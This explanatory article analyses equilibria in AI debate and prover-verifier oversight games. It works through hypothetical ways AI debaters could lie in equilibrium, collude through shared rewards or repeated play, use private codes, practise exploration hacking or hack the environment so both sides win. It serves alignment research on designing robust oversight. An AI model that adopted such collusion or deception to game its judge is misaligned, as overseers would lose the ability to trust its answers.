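# Multiple and dishonest equilibria in debate and verifier games

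## Oversight games and why they can have several equilibria

Debate and prover-verifier games are methods for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. In both, capable AI systems argue for answers to a weaker judge, and training reinforces the arguments that convince the judge. The designers hope to set the rules so that honest argument wins most often. A system that learns to play well would then learn to be honest, even on questions whose answers nobody could grade directly.

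An oversight game is a game whose players include AI systems and an overseer, and whose designer chooses the rewards to encourage correct answers. Researchers usually assess such a game by its equilibria, the outcomes at which no player has a reason to change what it does. Many games have several equilibria. The same rules and rewards can support one in which the overseer learns the truth and another in which the overseer learns nothing, so a proof that the good equilibrium exists does not rule out the bad one.

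### One question, two games

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate with the example of a traveler who asks an AI system where to go on vacation and gets the answer "Alaska". The traveler knows her own tastes but cannot tell from that answer whether a better destination exists. In debate, two AI debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge, here the traveler, reads the whole exchange and names a winner. Each debater tries to maximize its own probability of winning, and because only one can win, whatever one gains the other loses.

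Suppose Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the traveler leans toward Bob. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until they reach a statement that the traveler can judge correctly and the losing side has nothing to add. The traveler follows a single line of argument, so she doesn't need to survey everything relevant to the two places. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use a debater's opening answer, because the game's purpose was to shape those answers.

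*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces a game with only one advocate. It suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether the traveler can get to Bali this month. A capable but untrusted prover sees the question and sends one message. A weaker, trusted verifier sees the question and the message and answers yes or no. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is correct. The verifier minimizes the average of −log p(y | x, z), where x is the question, z the message, y the correct answer and p the probability the verifier assigns to an answer. The prover minimizes the same expression with "yes" in place of y.

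The designers want this game to produce a verifier that is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it to answer yes when yes is correct, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it to answer yes when yes is wrong. In one illustration, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send coordinates, and the verifier learns to look there. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most plus-like patch, and the verifier rejects them. Later work with language models divides the prover's job in two. In the game of Kirchner and colleagues (2024), as *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) summarizes it, a helpful prover produces correct answers that the verifier should accept, and a sneaky prover produces incorrect answers that may fool it.

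### Equilibria, payoffs and the status of the judge

A strategy is a rule for what a player does in every situation it may face. A best reply is a strategy that earns a player the most, given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others, so no player gains by changing its strategy alone. Two players may both prefer another equilibrium and still keep their current strategies, because reaching it would require both to change together.

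Games also differ in how far the players' interests conflict. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same total. Debate before a given judge is constant-sum. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the first debater's expected payoff as the probability that the verifier outputs 1, and the second debater's as one minus that probability. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same payoff. The prover-verifier game mixes the two types, because the prover and verifier want the same verdict when the true answer is yes and opposite verdicts when it is no.

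The conflict is useful, since Anil and colleagues found that verifiers trained alongside fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* derives a similar result for a related game in which searchers supply evidence to a text generator. Without a sneaky searcher, the helpful searcher settles on the easiest evidence and the generator's threshold for accepting evidence falls to zero.

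Whether the receiver can check the messages also matters. Economists call messages cheap talk when sending them does not itself reduce the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot check them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines cheap talk through payoffs that do not depend on the messages, so a message can make a difference only by changing what a listener does. Debate is partly cheap talk. In the model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), the judge can verify one elementary fact per debate. If a debater lies about such a fact, the opponent can point to the lie and the judge can test and penalize it, so the lie is a losing move. The judge has no such safeguard against lies it cannot test. For example, the traveler can look up the waiting time for a passport but not whether she would regret choosing Alaska.

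The judge is a player in the game only if it learns. Kovařík and Carey keep the judge fixed while the debaters train and treat it as a parameter of the game, so only the debaters choose strategies. A judge that is trained too has its own best replies. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), for example, training alternates between the verifier and the language models that write for it, and each starts again from its base model in every round.

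In practice, the distinction between a fixed judge and a player with its own rewards is somewhat less clear. Anil and colleagues trained a verifier, froze it, and then optimized the prover's messages directly against it, and the protocol still worked. Irving and colleagues expected a learned model to replace the human in most debates, but they wanted that model to predict the human's decisions, which makes it closer to a fixed judge than to a player.

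### The smallest signaling game

A trained judge and a prover have to work out together what messages mean, and that alone is enough to produce several equilibria. The philosopher David Lewis set out the basic model in 1969. A sender observes which of two equally likely states holds and sends one of two messages. A receiver sees the message but not the state, and picks one of two actions. Each state has one right action, and both players earn 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise. The messages have no intrinsic meaning, as *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* points out, so any meaning has to come from how the players use them.

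In the travel example, the two states are that the traveler's passport will arrive in time and that it will not. The messages are "go" and "stay", and the actions are booking Bali and not booking it. The sender and receiver each have four deterministic rules. The players always earn the same amount, so a single number gives what both earn under each pair of rules.

| Sender's rule | Receiver follows the word | Receiver does the opposite | Receiver always books | Receiver never books |
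|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code ("go" if the passport will arrive, "stay" if not) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reverse code ("stay" if the passport will arrive, "go" if not) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always "go" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always "stay" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* defines an equilibrium as a pair of such rules where neither side can do better by changing only its own. In the table, the sender changes its rule by moving up or down a column, and the receiver by moving along a row.

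The plain code with a receiver who follows the word is an equilibrium. Both players earn 1, the most the game offers, and either one who deviates alone lowers the payoff to 1/2 or 0. The reverse code with a receiver who does the opposite is an equilibrium for the same reason. Both equilibria are separating, since the sender behaves differently in the two states and the receiver can tell them apart. The same pair appears in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026), a paper on learning that includes a class of games with two pure separating equilibria, one in which the messages match the states and one in which they are swapped.

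If the sender always says "go" and the receiver always books, both earn 1/2, no better than a guess. If the sender alone switches to the plain code, the receiver still books every time and the payoff stays at 1/2. If the receiver alone starts to follow the word, it only ever hears "go", so it still books every time and earns 1/2. Neither player gains by switching, so this is also an equilibrium. The same check shows that the other three combinations in the lower right corner of the table are equilibria too. Game theorists call these babbling equilibria. The messages carry no information, and the receiver ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has at least one babbling equilibrium. But not every pair of strategies that earns 1/2 is an equilibrium. If the sender always says "go" and the receiver follows the word, the sender can raise the payoff to 1 by switching to the plain code.

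Random strategies add more babbling equilibria but no partly informative ones. If "go" is even slightly more likely in one state than in the other, the receiver's best reply is to treat it as a sign of that state. The sender's best reply to such a receiver is to signal the state perfectly. Every equilibrium of this game therefore has a payoff of either 1 or 1/2.

Garrido-Merchán analyzes the same game and points out that if the players finish training without using their messages, the learning process may still have worked as intended and converged to a babbling equilibrium, in which case a better optimizer would not help. Two separate runs can also settle on opposite codes, so that players from one run misunderstand players from the other. Language models start with an advantage over Lewis's players because "go" already means go in the text they learned from, but the payoffs don't reward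 them for keeping that meaning.

### Three different claims about honesty

An argument for an oversight game may show that an honest equilibrium exists, that every equilibrium is honest, or that training reaches an honest equilibrium. These claims need different evidence. In the traveler's game, the plain code is an honest equilibrium, but some other equilibria are not honest, so the first claim is true and the second is false. We can't say whether training reaches the plain code until we specify the learning rule and the starting point.

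Anil and colleagues prove that a good equilibrium exists in their game but is not the only one. When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, before the question appears, any complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover. Convergence to an equilibrium is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good protocol. They call this failure a coordination problem, since neither player can adopt a protocol alone, and they show that changing the order of moves changes the result.

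For debate, Irving and colleagues hoped for the stronger property, that in all Nash equilibria both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They separately hoped that some form of gradient descent, such as self-play, can find approximate equilibria and remain stable near them. They worried about instability because debaters might learn honesty, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to opponents that drift back into it. Kovařík and Carey build the stronger property into their definition of a truth-promoting debate, which requires every Nash equilibrium to lead to an outcome without error. They also note that all Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give each player the same expected payoff. This does not ensure honesty, because a pair of honest debaters and a pair of equally matched liars can both split their wins evenly.

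In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. A developer who relies on debate must show separately that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium and that the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases at such equilibria. The first claim can be false even if the second is true. For example, a model might avoid trying strategies that would earn high reward, so that training never reinforces them. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues write that nobody currently knows how to guarantee that it won't happen. In his talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau also separates the theoretical claim about equilibria from the empirical evidence that a developer needs about training.

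Little theory so far connects the two. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), very little earlier work analyzes learning in debate, and the work that exists treats debate as a repeated game with a fixed payoff matrix. Classic results then guarantee that the average of play over time converges to an equilibrium. These models assume that the equilibrium answer is correct, and their debaters never have to learn how the verifier decides. The guarantee also applies to the average over a whole training run, not to the model that the developer has at the end.

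### Honest messages and correct verdicts

So far "honest equilibrium" has covered both what the players say and what the judge concludes, though one can be true when the other is false. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) defines honesty by the messages alone, regardless of how the listener interprets them. A message with an accepted meaning is a lie if the true state falls outside that meaning. A strategy is honest if its message is true in every state and dishonest if it includes a lie in at least one.

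By this definition, a sender who uses the reverse code lies in both states, but the traveler still books exactly when she should. Sobel shows that relabeling the messages in any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, and adjusting the receiver's reading to match, gives another equilibrium. As long as the players share a common language and the receiver's decision varies, a dishonest sender can therefore produce the same decisions in the same states. An overseer who measures only how often the verdict is right cannot distinguish the plain code from the reverse code.

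True messages can also lead to a wrong verdict. Kovařík and Carey study debates in which each statement reveals one true fact, and the judge updates correctly on those facts but will consider only a limited number of them. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of three switches is on. Each switch is on or off with equal probability, and each debater may reveal one. After seeing any two switches, the judge still puts the probability of an odd number at one half. Their scoring rule penalizes a debater for the distance between its answer and the judge's final belief, so the best answer is "one half". This is always off by 1/2, because the true answer is either yes or no. With three rounds the problem disappears, because either debater could reveal all the switches alone.

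Developers have reason to care about both the judge's verdict and the debater's answer. The verdict determines the reward during training, but afterward people may read the answer without a judge. If the answer is in reverse code, they will act on the wrong meaning, even when the judge's verdict was accurate.

Four kinds of unwanted equilibrium follow from these distinctions. In a babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information and the judge ignores them, as when the prover sends boilerplate and the verifier decides from the question alone. In a pooling equilibrium, senders with right and wrong answers behave alike. Every prover might submit the same confident itinerary, whether or not the passport will arrive, because the verifier would reject anything unusual. In a mutually dishonest equilibrium, every debater argues falsely and none would gain by being the only honest one. Both debaters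 might tell the traveler that she needs no passport when she does, because she would vote against whichever one admitted it. In an equilibrium with a private code, messages inform the judge but mislead anyone who takes them at face value, as when the prover and verifier use "stay" to mean "go". These kinds can overlap, since a sender who says "go" in both states is pooling, and if the receiver also ignores the word, the equilibrium is also babbling.

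## Honest and dishonest equilibria when the judge is fixed

When the judge is fixed, debate is a constant-sum game between the two debaters, and the judge's way of deciding is part of the rules. The debaters don't face the coordination problem that can keep a sender and a receiver in a babbling equilibrium. They may still lie, depending mostly on which arguments win the judge's vote.

### Equal payoffs, different answers

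Let u(a, b) be the probability that the first debater wins when it plays strategy a and its opponent plays b. If debates have a limited length and a finite vocabulary, each debater has finitely many deterministic strategies and can also randomize among them. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers every such game:

max over a of min over b of u(a, b) = min over b of max over a of u(a, b) = v

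The value of the game is v. The first debater has a strategy that wins with probability at least v against any opponent, and the second has a strategy that keeps that probability at or below v. The first debater therefore wins with probability exactly v in every Nash equilibrium.

Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. If (a, b) and (a′, b′) are both equilibria, then so are (a, b′) and (a′, b). The proof is a chain of inequalities:

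u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) ≥ u(a′, b′) ≥ u(a, b′) ≥ u(a, b)

Each inequality in the chain holds because a debater cannot gain by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal, and each strategy is also a best reply to the opponent's strategy from the other equilibrium. Debaters from two separate training runs can therefore play each other and still each get the value of the game. Signaling games lack this property, so players from runs with opposite codes misunderstand each other.

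The constant sum also makes equilibria easier to compute. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) notes that debaters can reach equilibrium by minimizing external regret, which is how much better a player would have done by always using the best single strategy in hindsight. In other games, this method guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be correlated.

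Equal payoffs do not imply equal answers, however. In the fact-revealing debates of Kovařík and Carey, each debater's answer is a number between 0 and 1. A debater loses points for its answer's distance from the judge's final belief and gains points for its opponent's distance, and a random draw decides who speaks first. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers form an interval. Its lower end is the judge's final belief when the debater arguing for the lower number speaks last, and its upper end is the belief when the debater arguing for the higher number speaks last. Whatever the opponent says, every answer inside the interval gives a debater the same expected payoff, and an answer outside it reduces that payoff by half the answer's distance from the interval.

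The interval of optimal answers can be wide. Suppose the question about the three switches is whether an odd number of them are on. This time the judge thinks each switch has only a 1% chance of being on, but all three are on. Each debater may reveal one fact, which can be irrelevant. If the judge learns that two switches are on, it puts the probability of an odd number at 1%, because it expects the third to be off. If it learns about only one switch, the probability is 98%, and if it learns about none, 3%. The last speaker can therefore make the judge's probability either high or low. Every answer from about 3% to 98% is optimal, although the true answer is 100%. In one equilibrium both debaters answer 3%, in another both answer 98%, and their expected payoffs are the same in both.

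Kovařík and Carey derive a practical test from this result. When both debaters give optimal answers, the one who speaks last gains an amount equal to the distance between the two answers. If reversing the speaking order changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

Removing the extra equilibria from a debate does not by itself make its answer correct. Suppose the question is whether a traveler would enjoy Alaska, and the evidence consists of independent reasons, which a judge can add up as log-odds (the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no). The judge starts undecided. There are ten mild reasons for yes, each worth 1, and two strong reasons for no, each worth 2. With all the evidence, the log-odds are 10 − 4 = 6, or a probability of 99.8%. But if each debater has time for only two reasons, the judge ends at 2 − 4 =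 −2, or 12%. Kovařík and Carey show that debates of this type have a single equilibrium answer, here 12%, regardless of speaking order.

### When honest and dishonest play can coexist

The interval describes answers on a scale, but many questions about honesty need only a simpler game in which each debater argues either honestly or dishonestly. Let q be the probability that an honest debater beats a dishonest one. When both debaters are honest or both are dishonest, each wins half the time. The table gives a debater's chance of winning.

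| | Opponent is honest | Opponent is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Debater is honest | 1/2 | q |
| Debater is dishonest | 1 − q | 1/2 |

If q is above 1/2, each player earns more by being honest, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to be honest. If q is below 1/2, each likewise earns more by being dishonest, so the only equilibrium is for both to be dishonest. At exactly 1/2, all four entries are the same and every combination is an equilibrium.

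Honest and dishonest equilibria can therefore coexist only if the two kinds of debater tie:

- If both debaters being honest is an equilibrium, switching to dishonesty does not pay, so 1 − q ≤ 1/2 and q ≥ 1/2.
- If both debaters being dishonest is an equilibrium, switching to honesty does not pay, so q ≤ 1/2. Hence q = 1/2.

The same holds when there are many ways to be honest and many ways to lie. By interchangeability, an honest strategy from one equilibrium and a dishonest strategy from another are also in equilibrium with each other, so each must win half the time. Therefore, if two liars are in a strict equilibrium with a fixed judge and constant-sum rewards, the judge prefers their lies to the truth, and helping the debaters coordinate would not change that.

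Training reaches only approximate equilibria, so near-ties also matter. If a debater ignores gains smaller than some tolerance α, both pairs are stable whenever q lies within α of 1/2. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, both are stable when the judge favors honesty 52% of the time. Irving and colleagues admit that their hope for honest play near the equilibrium "is far from a solid argument".

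The value of q also varies from question to question, and debaters see the question before they choose whether to be honest. Suppose honesty wins 90% of the time on four-fifths of questions but only 30% of the time on the rest. Honesty then wins 78% of the time overall, but the best strategy is to lie on the questions where it wins only 30% of the time.

An experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how this can happen. Two programs debated which digit a handwritten image showed. The judge was an image classifier, trained beforehand and frozen, that saw only the pixels the debaters revealed. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit announced in advance. Both chose their pixels by searching through possible moves, so the results approximate best play and are little evidence of what training would find. With six pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of images,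 even though the liar could use whichever of the nine false digits worked best. With four pixels, it won on 85.2%. When the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest program won on 74.4% of images with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

Averaged over images, q is well above 1/2. But on about 11% of images in the six-pixel game, the liar had a winning lie, and a debater free to choose its claim would do best to use it. These lies followed a pattern, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules caused this. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest debater could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

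Kovařík and Carey describe two other ways the rules can favor the liar. Sometimes the honest debater needs more time than the rules allow. Suppose a trip works only if all ten bookings go through, the judge gives each an even chance, and each debater can make five statements. If the honest debater confirms five bookings while its opponent talks about something else, the judge's belief that the trip will work rises only to 1/32, even if all ten bookings have gone through. A liar can also stall by raising alarming problems that have simple fixes, each of which takes the honest debater a turn to explain. With enough such problems, the judge runs out of patience before the honest debater reaches its main argument.

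An exact tie can occur when the judge has no access to any fact that separates the true answer from a false one. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. A judge who always sides with the first speaker also produces a tie, because each debater wins half its debates whatever it says.

Two debaters who give the same wrong answer also each win half the time, but they are in equilibrium only if neither could win more often by switching to the true answer. If q is 0.8, either debater could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 80% by switching. This doesn't establish whether debaters would learn to switch during training.

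### Rewards that both debaters share

The tie result depends on the game being constant-sum. Suppose the traveler wants to go to Bali and gives each debater a bonus b when both falsely tell her she can. Two dishonest debaters now earn 1/2 + b each, and the other payoffs don't change. Two honest debaters are still in equilibrium when q is at least 1/2, and two dishonest debaters are in equilibrium when q is at most 1/2 + b. With a bonus of 0.1, both pairs are equilibria for every q from 0.5 to 0.6, and both debaters prefer the dishonest one.

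A shared penalty has the same effect. If both debaters lose c whenever they disagree, a debater who exposes a lie earns only q − c, so mutual lying is stable up to q = 1/2 + c. Kovařík and Carey warn against both rewarding two answers that seem good and penalizing an inconclusive debate, because each gives the debaters a reason not to report each other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but rejected the idea for a similar reason. The designers have no independent way to recognize honesty, so the debaters could collect the reward with lies that sound consistent.

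Remembering earlier debates is not enough to let debaters arrange a truce. Irving and colleagues point out that optimal play stays the same when a constant-sum game repeats. A debater can secure the value of the game in every round, and its opponent can reward it for staying silent only by giving up winnings.

Two debaters can sustain mutual lying if they remember past debates and share a bonus for lying. Let q be 0.8 and let two liars again earn a bonus of 0.1 each. In a single debate, both debaters argue honestly, because turning honest against a liar raises a debater's payoff from 0.6 to 0.8. Now suppose the debates repeat, and each debater lies until the other exposes it, then argues honestly forever. A debater that exposes the other gets 0.8 once and 0.5 in every later debate, instead of 0.6 every time. If it values the next debate at a fraction d of the current one, it keeps lying when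 0.6 ≥ 0.8(1 − d) + 0.5d, which means d is at least 2/3.

The best policy also depends on how the developer assigns the reward. Irving and colleagues propose using the same weights for both debaters, so that neither is stronger. The game stays constant-sum as long as training rewards each side's statements for that side's result. If training instead rewards the model for the sum of both results, that sum is always 1 and doesn't depend on who argued better. With the traveler's bonus added, the model earns 1 + 2b for lying on both sides and 1 for any other combination. Joint lying is then the best policy even if the judge would catch a lone liar every time.

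Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations. To prevent a related leak, they would treat these activations as fixed inputs, so that training cannot adjust one debater's activations to change the other's behavior. They also mention that a capable debater might hack the environment so that both sides win forever, in which case the game would no longer be constant-sum.

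### Which equilibria have to be right

Even with constant-sum rewards, the minimax theorem's implications for truth depend on whether the debaters choose their answers. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the rules assign one debater to argue for yes and the other for no, and whoever has the correct side can win with at least a certain probability against any opponent. Because all equilibria have the same value, that probability holds in every one of them, so the verdict is reliable even if there are many equilibria.

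When debaters choose their own answers, the game is symmetric, so its value is 1/2 for every question, whatever the true answer is. Irving and colleagues prefer this version because nobody has to lie. Their experiment with assigned sides was a way to test it, because if the honest player wins against any liar, honesty is also the best choice for a debater who is free to choose. This inference is sound for each question on which the honest player wins, but not for a set of questions on which the honest player wins only on average.

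Under Kovařík and Carey's definition, which covers every Nash equilibrium, a debate can be truth-promoting to different degrees. The worst-case version measures the largest error that any equilibrium can produce in any possible world. A milder version averages the error over worlds and over the debaters' random choices but still has to hold in every equilibrium. The three-switch debate fails the worst-case version badly, because when all three switches are on, one of its equilibria has both debaters answer 0.03. It does well on the milder version if the judge's 1% estimates are accurate, since all three switches are then on in only one world in a million and the average error is about 0.02 in every equilibrium.

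Another measure is the probability that the debaters give the right answer in a randomly chosen Nash equilibrium. In the same debate, with all three switches on and every optimal answer equally likely, the chance of an answer within 0.1 of the truth is about 8%. This measure gives partial credit to protocols that the stricter standard rejects. Its weakness is the random choice. At q = 1/2, the equilibria include every mixture of honest and dishonest play, so the result depends on how one weights them, and nothing in training makes the debaters choose evenly among them.

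Debate also has a weaker guarantee than soundness, which holds against any prover, however dishonest. In debate, the judge is guaranteed to reach the right conclusion only if at least one debater is honest, which doesn't cover a debate between two liars. The equilibrium argument is supposed to cover that case, since a liar who could win more often by telling the truth has a reason to switch. The argument works when honesty wins more often than not against every lie, but fails when honesty only ties with a lie or when the debaters share a reward.

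The recent paper *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to the strict standard. It counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads the answering debater to "correctly answer almost all questions". The debater may make rare mistakes over a given distribution of questions, but a protocol with a bad equilibrium fails even if it also has a good one. The paper's theorem concerns approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which the answering debater commits first. Under conditions on how the problem breaks into parts, that debater is right with probability above 1 − 5ε in every such equilibrium, where ε is a small error parameter.

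Because the game is zero-sum, the theorem also covers every Nash equilibrium in which neither debater randomizes. In such an equilibrium, the answering debater cannot gain by switching while its opponent keeps the same strategy, so it also cannot gain when the opponent can choose a new best reply to each switch.

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues is less exact on this point. They require both debaters to be honest in "the global equilibrium" of the game, and explain this to mean that no dishonest answer would earn a higher reward. But a dishonest answer that earns the same reward as an honest one can also be part of an equilibrium, so the explanation is weaker than the requirement. To exclude such ties, honesty must earn strictly more than dishonesty, by a margin larger than the error that remains after training.

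### What rule should the judge follow?

All these results take the judge's rule as given. In July 2020, abramdemski (2020) started an exchange on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, about what that rule should be. *How should AI debate be judged?* asks for a rule that makes the equilibrium truthful, that gives useful feedback before the debaters reach it, and that a person could plausibly follow throughout training.

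abramdemski argues that the obvious rule for the judge, voting for whichever answer seems more likely to be true, fails both early and late in training. In the example, debaters must add up a long list of numbers before a judge who can add only two at a time. An honest debater is supposed to state the sum of each half of the list, then split any disputed half in the same way, and so on until the judge can check a single addition. Early in training, the judge has no reason to believe these intermediate claims, so the debater gets no reward for making them. Late in training, the judge has learned that the first debater picks the best answer and leaves the second with a worse one. The judge then believes the first debater whatever it says, and may treat even a proven lie as a mistake that doesn't affect the answer. In the q-game's terms this is a tie, because the first debater's reward no longer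 depends on its honesty.

abramdemski argues that two other rules are no better. Treating every unrefuted statement as true, as judges of school debates do, rewards whoever speaks last. Making the first debater caught in a falsehood lose rewards saying as little as possible. Under this rule, a debater can claim that the sum is 92, refuse to break it down, and win because the judge trusts the claim.

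Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, replied that the judge's trust should depend on how much time remains. If nobody challenges a statement while N further steps are available, the judge may assume that the debater who made it could have defended it for N steps. With no steps left, the judge relies on its own best guess. A debater who justifies its claims then beats one who does not, unless the opponent challenges the justification. When the debaters disagree about a smaller claim, a shorter debate about that claim decides the whole result. Christiano conceded that how much a judge can infer from a statement being defensible for N steps was "basically the open research question".

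Vanessa Kosoy defended the honest judge but proposed assigning each debater a side of a yes-or-no question, so that the judge cannot guess from the speaking order who is right. abramdemski agreed that this greatly reduces the problem, but noted that with assigned sides we can no longer ask whether truth-telling is an equilibrium, only whether debate usually exposes false claims.

For open questions, Kosoy suggested that the judge give each answer a probability of being true, p1 and p2, and give the debaters payoffs of p1 − p2 and p2 − p1. This game is zero-sum, and Kosoy expected both debaters to answer honestly in equilibrium. abramdemski objected that two debaters running on the same network will often give the same answer, right or wrong, and then receive no feedback. Awarding ties to the first debater would push the second to find a different answer, but once the first has picked the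 best one, the second can only offer a plausible lie. Kosoy replied that a payoff of zero does not stop a learning algorithm from looking for something better. Rohin Shah treated this as an ordinary exploration problem. A developer could sample new answers whenever the two match, or reward variety at first and then phase out the reward. Vojtěch Kovařík, who had modeled debate with Carey, thought that letting the second debater repeat the first one's answer might give worse feedback but better equilibria.

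Much of this disagreement is about whether training finds the honest equilibrium, rather than whether one exists. Kosoy also raised a problem that no payoff rule for the debaters can solve. As the answers improve, a judge may get used to giving high scores and stop examining the arguments, even when the debate treats both sides alike. The judge is then no longer fixed, so the tie result no longer applies.

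## Babbling and pooling when the judge is trained too

A judge that trains alongside the debaters has to learn whether their messages are worth reading. It may end up in a babbling equilibrium like those of the passport game. A short proof shows why every cheap-talk game has such equilibria.

### Why babbling is always an equilibrium

*Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies games with finitely many states and actions, which suits a judge with a short list of possible verdicts. A state ω is drawn with probability μ(ω), the sender sees it and sends a message m, and the receiver replies with an action a. The payoffs u_S(ω, a) and u_R(ω, a) do not depend on m.

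Let a* be the receiver's best action when it knows nothing beyond the prior μ. Suppose the sender draws its message from the same lottery λ in every state, and the receiver takes a* after every message. By Bayes' rule, the receiver's belief after reading m is

P(ω | m) = λ(m) μ(ω) / Σ λ(m) μ(ω′) = μ(ω)

where the sum runs over all states ω′. The message leaves the belief unchanged, so a* is still the best action. The sender gets u_S(ω, a*) whatever it sends, so it cannot gain by changing its messages. Neither player gains by deviating alone, which proves that babbling is an equilibrium. If the lottery leaves some messages out, the receiver can treat them like the ones that the sender does use.

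The proof does not use the sender's payoffs, so as long as messages are cheap talk, a designer cannot remove babbling by making those payoffs depend on both the truth and the verdict. The proof also covers several senders. If none of their messages depends on the state, the receiver's belief stays at the prior, and no sender acting alone can change the receiver's action.

Babichenko and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a game also has an equilibrium better for the receiver than babbling is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works for all such games. When the receiver has only two actions, such as accept and reject, their algorithm finds the sender's best equilibrium in linear time.

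### A judge that is right 70% of the time

Suppose an AI system proposes an answer to each question, and 70% of its proposals are correct. Two debaters, an advocate and a critic, know whether a proposal is correct, but the judge does not. The advocate earns 1 when the judge accepts the proposal, and the critic earns 1 when the judge rejects it. The judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

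Suppose the advocate calls every proposal correct and the critic calls every proposal wrong. The transcript is then unrelated to whether the proposal is correct. A judge that always accepts earns 0.7 on average, and it can't do better by basing its verdict on the transcript. Any such rule amounts to accepting some share p of the proposals regardless of correctness, which earns 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), at most 0.7. Because the judge always accepts, the advocate always wins and the critic always loses whatever they say, so lying doesn't reduce their payoffs. No player can improve its payoff by changing its strategy alone.

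The critic and judge could both do better by changing their strategies together, but the change would not last. Suppose the critic starts to concede correct proposals, and the judge rejects only those that the critic contests. The judge then earns 1 and the critic 0.3. But the critic could now earn 1 by contesting every proposal.

The minimax theorem extends this to every strategy. For any fixed rule the judge uses to read transcripts, the advocate and critic play a constant-sum game. If the judge can check nothing they say, that game is the same for correct and incorrect proposals, so the judge accepts both kinds with the same probability v, the value of the game. The judge then earns 0.7v + 0.3(1 − v). Because it could earn 0.7 by ignoring the debaters, v must be 1 in equilibrium. With these rewards and no checkable statements, the judge is therefore right 70% of the time in every equilibrium.

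Babbling, pooling and mutual dishonesty can all produce this 70%, but they are different faults. Babbling is a failure to convey information, and babbling debaters may still be truthful. If the advocate always says that 70% of proposals are correct and the critic always says that 30% are wrong, their statements are true but give the judge no information about the particular proposal it is judging.

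In pooling, a debater behaves the same way whether the proposal is right or wrong, though the judge may pay attention to the message. For example, the advocate might submit the same polished defense of every proposal because the judge would reject anything that looked different. The judge's verdict depends on the message, but the advocate never sends one that would reveal this.

In mutual dishonesty, both players make false statements. For every proposal, the advocate might cite an invented source and the critic an invented error. With a fixed judge, honest and dishonest equilibria could coexist only if honesty and dishonesty earned the same reward. When the judge is trained too, the players make the rewards equal themselves, because their messages are uninformative and the judge learns to ignore them.

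A developer cannot tell from accuracy alone which fault is present. Garrido-Merchán recommends measuring whether messages depend on what the sender privately knows, and whether the receiver's actions depend on the messages. Babbling fails both tests. The advocate with the polished defense fails the first but could pass the second, because the receiver could still react if a tester inserted an unusual message. Neither test detects invented sources, so somebody has to look the sources up.

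### How the prior decides a pooled verdict

Without the critic, the game has one prover, who earns 1 when the judge accepts. If the prover behaves the same way for right and wrong answers, the judge can use only the prior. When 70% of answers are correct, the judge accepts all of them, including the wrong ones, so the system has no soundness. When 30% are correct, it rejects all of them, and the system has no completeness. The judge earns 0.7 in both cases.

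Whether the prover would benefit from changing this depends on the prior. At 70%, the judge accepts everything, so the prover earns 1 and would fall to 0.7 if the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones. At 30%, the prover earns nothing and would gain from honest communication, but messages the judge can't check don't help, because a prover with a wrong answer would copy any message that got right answers accepted.

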